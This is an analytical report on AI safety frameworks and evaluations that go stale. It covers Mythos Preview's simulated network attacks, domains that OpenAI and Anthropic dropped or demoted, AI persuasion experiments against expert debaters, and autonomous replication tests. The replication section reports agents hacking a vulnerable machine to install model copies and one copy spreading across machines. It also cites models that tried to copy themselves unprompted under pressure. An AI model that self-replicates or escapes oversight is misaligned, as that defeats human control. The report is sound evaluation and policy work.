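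AISI sets a much higher limit, 100 million tokens, for its simulated attacks on whole computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. An average gain of six steps was enough to produce the first complete attacks by any model, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so these results are a lower bound.

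### Two versions with one name

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training). The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier one had never completed.

Each checkpoint had only ten attempts, so a change from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger.

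Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partner organisations the stronger version on 7 April, so AISI's first published results described a weaker system than the one those partners were using. Some commentators then argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early version but not the later one.

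An evaluator who had written "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" in a file would have been right about one checkpoint and wrong about the other, though both had the same name. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it tested a near-final version of o1 and then trained it further, but the score was far enough from the threshold that the change was harmless. An evaluator who retests only when a company releases a new model would miss this kind of improvement. AISI likewise notes that its estimates can change with later iterations of a model, even without a new release.

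Evaluators can easily record the checkpoint, token budget and scaffold beside every score, and treat the score as evidence about that combination only. A reader who later learns that the product runs on a different checkpoint, or that attackers can use 40 times as many tokens, will know to re-examine the old result.

### How much danger the results show

None of these tests shows that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended organisation. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. In July, AISI still warned that its networks lacked active defenders.

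The Firefox test was also artificial, because it left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an attack can do, and other protections. The same protections were missing when Opus 4.6 had its two successes, so the comparison between the models is fair, but 72% is not the rate at which Mythos Preview could successfully attack people who use Firefox. In outside tests reported in Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a different kind of sandbox that was properly configured and up to date.

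However, missing defences do not explain the whole gap between the models. Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, with that component's standard protections on. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of them. No other model did so with any in the same harness, though one succeeded with two when it used a private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

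The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than in the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to help defenders search, so the rise may reflect more searching as well as a better model. Some earlier models were also already good at finding vulnerabilities.

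Mythos Preview had modest results on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and several AI tools had already examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and made four mistaken reports, and curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. This did not mean that curl had few flaws left. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that the version due on 14 October would fix 22, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward. Some of those may have entered the code after Mythos Preview examined it.

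Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, raised a broader objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued in May that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch AI's index of general capability, citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. He also complained that METR's best-known graph uses a success threshold of only 50%, which is a poor indicator of whether a model is reliable.

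AISI's 80% measure partly addresses the second complaint. Doubts about the general index are harder to settle. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes unpublished benchmarks. By that measure, its models' progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 in the period leading to Mythos Preview, depending on where the company divides the earlier period from the later one. Anthropic also warns that few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely.

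If Marcus is right about the general index, the model was near the trend overall but about seven months ahead of it in hacking. That makes skipping domains more worrying for a developer, because the general score alone would have given little reason to run a new cyber test. Anthropic's old measure of effective compute could also miss a jump in a single domain.

### Why testers caught the jump

Developers did not skip the cyberattack domain. Anthropic had built the Firefox test only a few months earlier because its models were doing so well on older benchmarks, and it ran the test on Mythos Preview before announcing the model. AISI and other outside groups also tested Mythos Preview. OpenAI had been treating its new models as High in this domain since February.

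The March statement did not wrongly clear Opus 4.6 either. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for the model to fall below, and it had said that the model's weakness at building exploits would probably not last in later models. That forecast was right, but it was little help for planning because Anthropic did not say when it expected the change.

Anthropic's staff had kept testing cyber capability even though the company's formal rules treated it lightly. After seeing the result, the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software. According to the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The restriction gave defenders some time to prepare, though Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

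A less attentive developer could easily have taken two successes in several hundred attempts as a good reason to stop testing exploit-building for a while. If Anthropic had put off its next test of that skill for six months, the longest interval its old policy allowed, it would have missed the jump in April and released Mythos 5 in June with the old result still on file. Its staff might have noticed the jump anyway. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But a developer may make this kind of discovery only after customers have the model.

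This jump is a poor guide to how much capabilities usually change in skipped domains. People are discussing it because it was so large, and the next model's gain was modest. Hacking also lends itself to faster progress than practical laboratory work, because a program can check the results and companies are already trying hard to improve the coding skills it depends on. Still, the Firefox result shows that the next model can make a near-zero score obsolete, even if that score came from a careful test with hundreds of attempts.

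## Domains that were dropped or tested less

Anthropic caught the 2026 jump in hacking ability because it kept testing a domain that its formal rules treated lightly. Other domains have received less attention over time. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, and its formal ratings stopped covering nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself. OpenAI still rates chemical weapons, but mainly by testing biology.

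OpenAI did not cite scores far below a threshold as a reason for any of these changes, so they are not strictly skip judgments. But they can still leave a developer relying on old evidence about an ability that has since grown.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined its persuasion levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

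In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what would replace the formal ratings: rules for how OpenAI's models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

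OpenAI included persuasion among catastrophic risks in 2023 but dropped it in 2025, although the amount of harm required for a risk to count as catastrophic had hardly changed. In 2025 it added five criteria, including that the harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain which criterion persuasion failed, but this one is a likely candidate because public opinion usually changes slowly.

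OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and kept cyberattack, although it had rated o1 Medium for persuasion and Low for cyberattack. Distance from the High threshold cannot explain that decision, because cyberattack was further from it.

In 2023, OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. The 2025 framework still mentions both, but in its research categories, which OpenAI need not test at each release. Persuasion itself is not a research category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, called this omission unacceptable. It accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but said this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

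Fortune (2025) also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests matter for persuasion because fine-tuning can make a model considerably more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which small open-source models trained specifically to persuade rivalled larger, more expensive ones. Post-training raised persuasiveness more than an increase in size did.

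In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework. The level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that DeepMind had developed new tests for this, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

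Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study that compared people who talked to AI models with a group that did not. Only some of the models had explicit instructions to steer people. DeepMind still called the capability level "exploratory", but kept it in the April 2026 version of its framework. The two companies therefore disagreed about whether persuasion belonged in a safety framework, as well as about how persuasive their models were.

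### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive models have become came after OpenAI's decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI model. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were prompted to rely on information, a strategy that earlier research had found most effective.

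The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had a lot of help. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 persuaders were among the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

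| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI changed people's agreement by about 13 points. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. No individual human persuader's estimated effect was above the AI average.

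The AI's advantage in persuasion came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

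Test settings therefore mattered as much here as they did on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. An evaluator who limited the AI to short, slow replies would have concluded that it only matched a well-prepared expert.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

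Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

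### Would this have counted as High?

The results go well beyond OpenAI's old description of Medium. The AI's effect was nearly three times that of a random member of the public, which is almost exactly the comparison OpenAI had used for that level.

High is harder to judge because OpenAI never specified how to measure a "country-wide change agent". The term could mean a national politician or campaign leader, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test one, and they acknowledge that politicians or experienced salespeople might do better than their experts. A national figure's influence also depends on reputation, media attention and existing followers, which a model in an anonymous chat does not have.

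OpenAI's 2023 reasoning still gives some support for a High rating. The company was worried about how persuasive a model could be at almost no cost, and a campaign that could hold millions of conversations at the level of a champion debater might influence an election. But the campaign would first have to get people to take part. In the experiments, paid volunteers typically talked about policy for 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that much time. The effect that remained months later was also small, which makes a lasting national influence less certain, though repeated conversations might strengthen the effect.

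The evidence would have justified a serious review of a Medium rating but does not clearly establish High. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. That difference is large, but the evidence does not meet the Critical definition, because 48% is far from "almost anyone" and giving away part of a £1 bonus is not a serious sacrifice.

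OpenAI's removal of persuasion looks like a policy choice rather than a stale judgment. The experiments don't refute its stated reason, because they measured changes of opinion and small donations, not deaths or economic damage. The effects also faded, which gives that reason some support, since a harm that wears off is not irremediable. But voters can't rerun an election when the persuasion wears off, and scam victims may never get their money back.

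Under its old framework, OpenAI would have had to publish a persuasion rating for each new model. Without those ratings, outsiders can't see whether OpenAI thinks its later models have passed the old threshold.

### How policies demoted autonomous replication

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction would have been rated Critical for autonomy. OpenAI could not have continued developing it unless safeguards lowered the rating.

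In 2025, OpenAI made replication a research category because, it said, its account of how the harm might happen was "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked domains receive. This is a reason to do more research on the danger, and it does not depend on how well current models can replicate.

The new definition is also narrow. It covers a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown or acquiring resources only when the model does so without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in another domain. A model that broke into other people's computers to copy itself would therefore fall at least partly under the cyberattack domain.

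Anthropic gave replication less weight in two stages. In October 2024, it stopped treating early signs of replication as a reason for its third level of safeguards. Instead, it relied on its checkpoint for AI research, the two-to-eight-hour software tasks, which it described as a step towards other abilities that might deserve similar attention, including replication. One reader in an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained the change and had promised only to look more closely once a model reached the checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic removed replication from its third-level thresholds altogether.

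Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* does not give replication its own section either. It instead has levels for AI research and for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). All three companies may still learn something about replication from tests of related skills, but none treats it as a separate threshold that could delay a release.

### From under 5% to over 60%

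The UK AI Security Institute kept testing for replication. Its benchmark, RepliBench, breaks replication into simpler tasks, such as passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

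An early-2023 result recorded as "cannot do the component tasks" would have been stale evidence two years later. OpenAI demoted replication in April 2025, towards the end of that rise in capability.

The institute cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. In 2025, the best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them.

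A model can succeed far more often at single stages than at the whole task, as in the 32-step hacking example. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. At 5% per stage, it would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts.

Repeated attempts can also make a score look stronger than it is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites RepliBench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to reach that threshold.

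### A test of the whole process

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together by telling AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy a model onto it and run the copy. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they copied an open-weight model called Qwen.

| Model | Released | Attempts, excluding refusals | Successful copies |
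|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

GPT-5.1's result resembles the rows of zeros discussed earlier. It failed all 85 attempts, which by the 3/*n* rule puts its success rate below about 3.5%. The version released four months later succeeded a third of the time, even though a rate that low might have looked like a safe reason to stop testing for a while. Opus 4.6 improved even more over a model released three months before it, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same month that the company dropped replication from its thresholds.

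All the models were good at breaking into the computer, but they differed much more in whether they could then install a working copy. Cyber tests alone could therefore have missed much of the improvement, which is a weakness of leaving replication by hacking to the cyber domain, as OpenAI's definition partly does.

The results fall well short of a model escaping human control. The target had a single, easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agents to copy a model rather than testing whether they would do so unprompted. The agents also did not have to overcome the security that protects a company's most capable models, though that security does not apply to open-weight models. Air and colleagues found that three of the four Qwen models they tested could copy themselves, in 13% to 33% of attempts that the model did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, one of them continued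 from copy to copy across three more machines before the researchers stopped it.

The evidence conflicts on whether models would try to replicate themselves unprompted. The UK institute reported no sign of models attempting this spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite experiments in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under operational pressure and with access to suitable computers.

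The old test results on replication are clearly out of date. It is less clear that the companies misjudged the danger, since nobody has shown a model surviving on real, defended systems. But OpenAI's own reason is weaker now, because researchers can describe and test much more of the replication process than they could in 2023.

### Nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons

OpenAI used to rate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons jointly, and the rating did not show how far a model was from the threshold for each kind. In 2025, the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories.

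OpenAI gave two main reasons. A working nuclear weapon requires scarce material, specialised equipment and largely classified expertise, so major obstacles would remain even with a model's advice. Researchers also need access to classified information to study the problem fully. OpenAI said it would keep testing whether its models refuse high-risk requests about weapons, and would ask US national security officials how best to assess the risk.

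The first reason partly concerns how far a person is from having a finished weapon, rather than how far a model is from a test threshold. A better score in nuclear physics would not give anyone the material for a bomb, so this reason should not go out of date merely because models improve, as an old hacking score does. It would weaken if models became good at helping people get past such obstacles, for example by finding ways to obtain restricted equipment unnoticed.

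The argument also applies better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so several of the obstacles OpenAI lists do not apply to it. OpenAI prioritizes nuclear weapons because they could do far more harm. That is a reason to study them first, but it does not show that models offer little help with radiological weapons.

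Google DeepMind still groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category. Anthropic had formal thresholds for all four in 2025, but its 2026 clause on when a new release needs a fresh analysis names only chemical and biological weapons. This change does not show that Anthropic stopped testing for the other two.

The secrecy makes OpenAI's choice hard to check from outside. If a government laboratory found that a model gave serious help with a nuclear weapon, it would have good reasons not to publish the result. The lack of a public reversal is therefore much weaker evidence of safety here than for hacking, where outside groups can run their own tests and report the results.

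OpenAI's framework still covers chemical weapons, in a joint category with biological ones. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This approach could miss a model that is dangerous in chemistry but scores low in biology.

The UK institute's results suggest that models improved in the opposite order. It asked models open-ended questions about each subject and compared their scores with those of people who had doctorates or similar experience. By 2025, the best models scored about 60% higher in biology than the experts did, while chemistry was still catching up. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, a biology test would tend to give early warning of chemistry risks. However, the questions covered ordinary science, so the results are only weak evidence about the practical work of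 making a chemical weapon.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in the biological and chemical category since July 2025, and it promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon. So a missed chemical result would now matter mainly for the Critical threshold, which a model reaches if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or use connected equipment to carry out the whole process of making one.

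### How each domain could return to regular testing

The table compares OpenAI's reasons with the later evidence, because it gave the fullest public explanation for reducing tests in these domains.

| Domain | OpenAI's reason | Was a low score part of it? | Later evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Does not fit the criteria for severe harm | No; models were closer to High than in cyberattack | AI beat expert persuaders, but most of the effect faded | Policy choice |
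| Autonomous replication | The account of the danger is not mature enough | No | Large gains on component tasks and on an easy version of the whole process | Old results are stale; real-world ability is unproven |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Physical obstacles and classified knowledge | No | Public test scores cannot settle it | Undecided |
| Chemical weapons | Biology is more severe and can serve as an indicator | No | Models were further ahead of experts in biology | Some support for the choice |

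When a domain is skipped because of policy or the state of research, rather than a low score, evaluators have no score to compare with the next result, so even a large gain in ability may not prompt anyone to reconsider the decision. The usual triggers for re-testing do not help, because they apply only to domains that a company has already decided to track.

OpenAI addresses part of this problem by promising periodic reviews of its research categories, and its safety advisers can recommend changes after seeing the results. According to the framework, the likely response for replication is to make it a tracked domain again. A review could check whether models can now complete the stages they failed in 2025, and whether they can do so on defended systems.

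Persuasion has no scheduled review of this kind because it is not a research category. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, and it reviews its list of tracked domains periodically or when it learns something significant. To decide whether persuasion should return to that list, OpenAI would need to know more than whether a model can win an argument. The most useful new evidence would show whether repeated conversations have lasting effects and whether they can change decisions with much higher stakes than a £1 donation.
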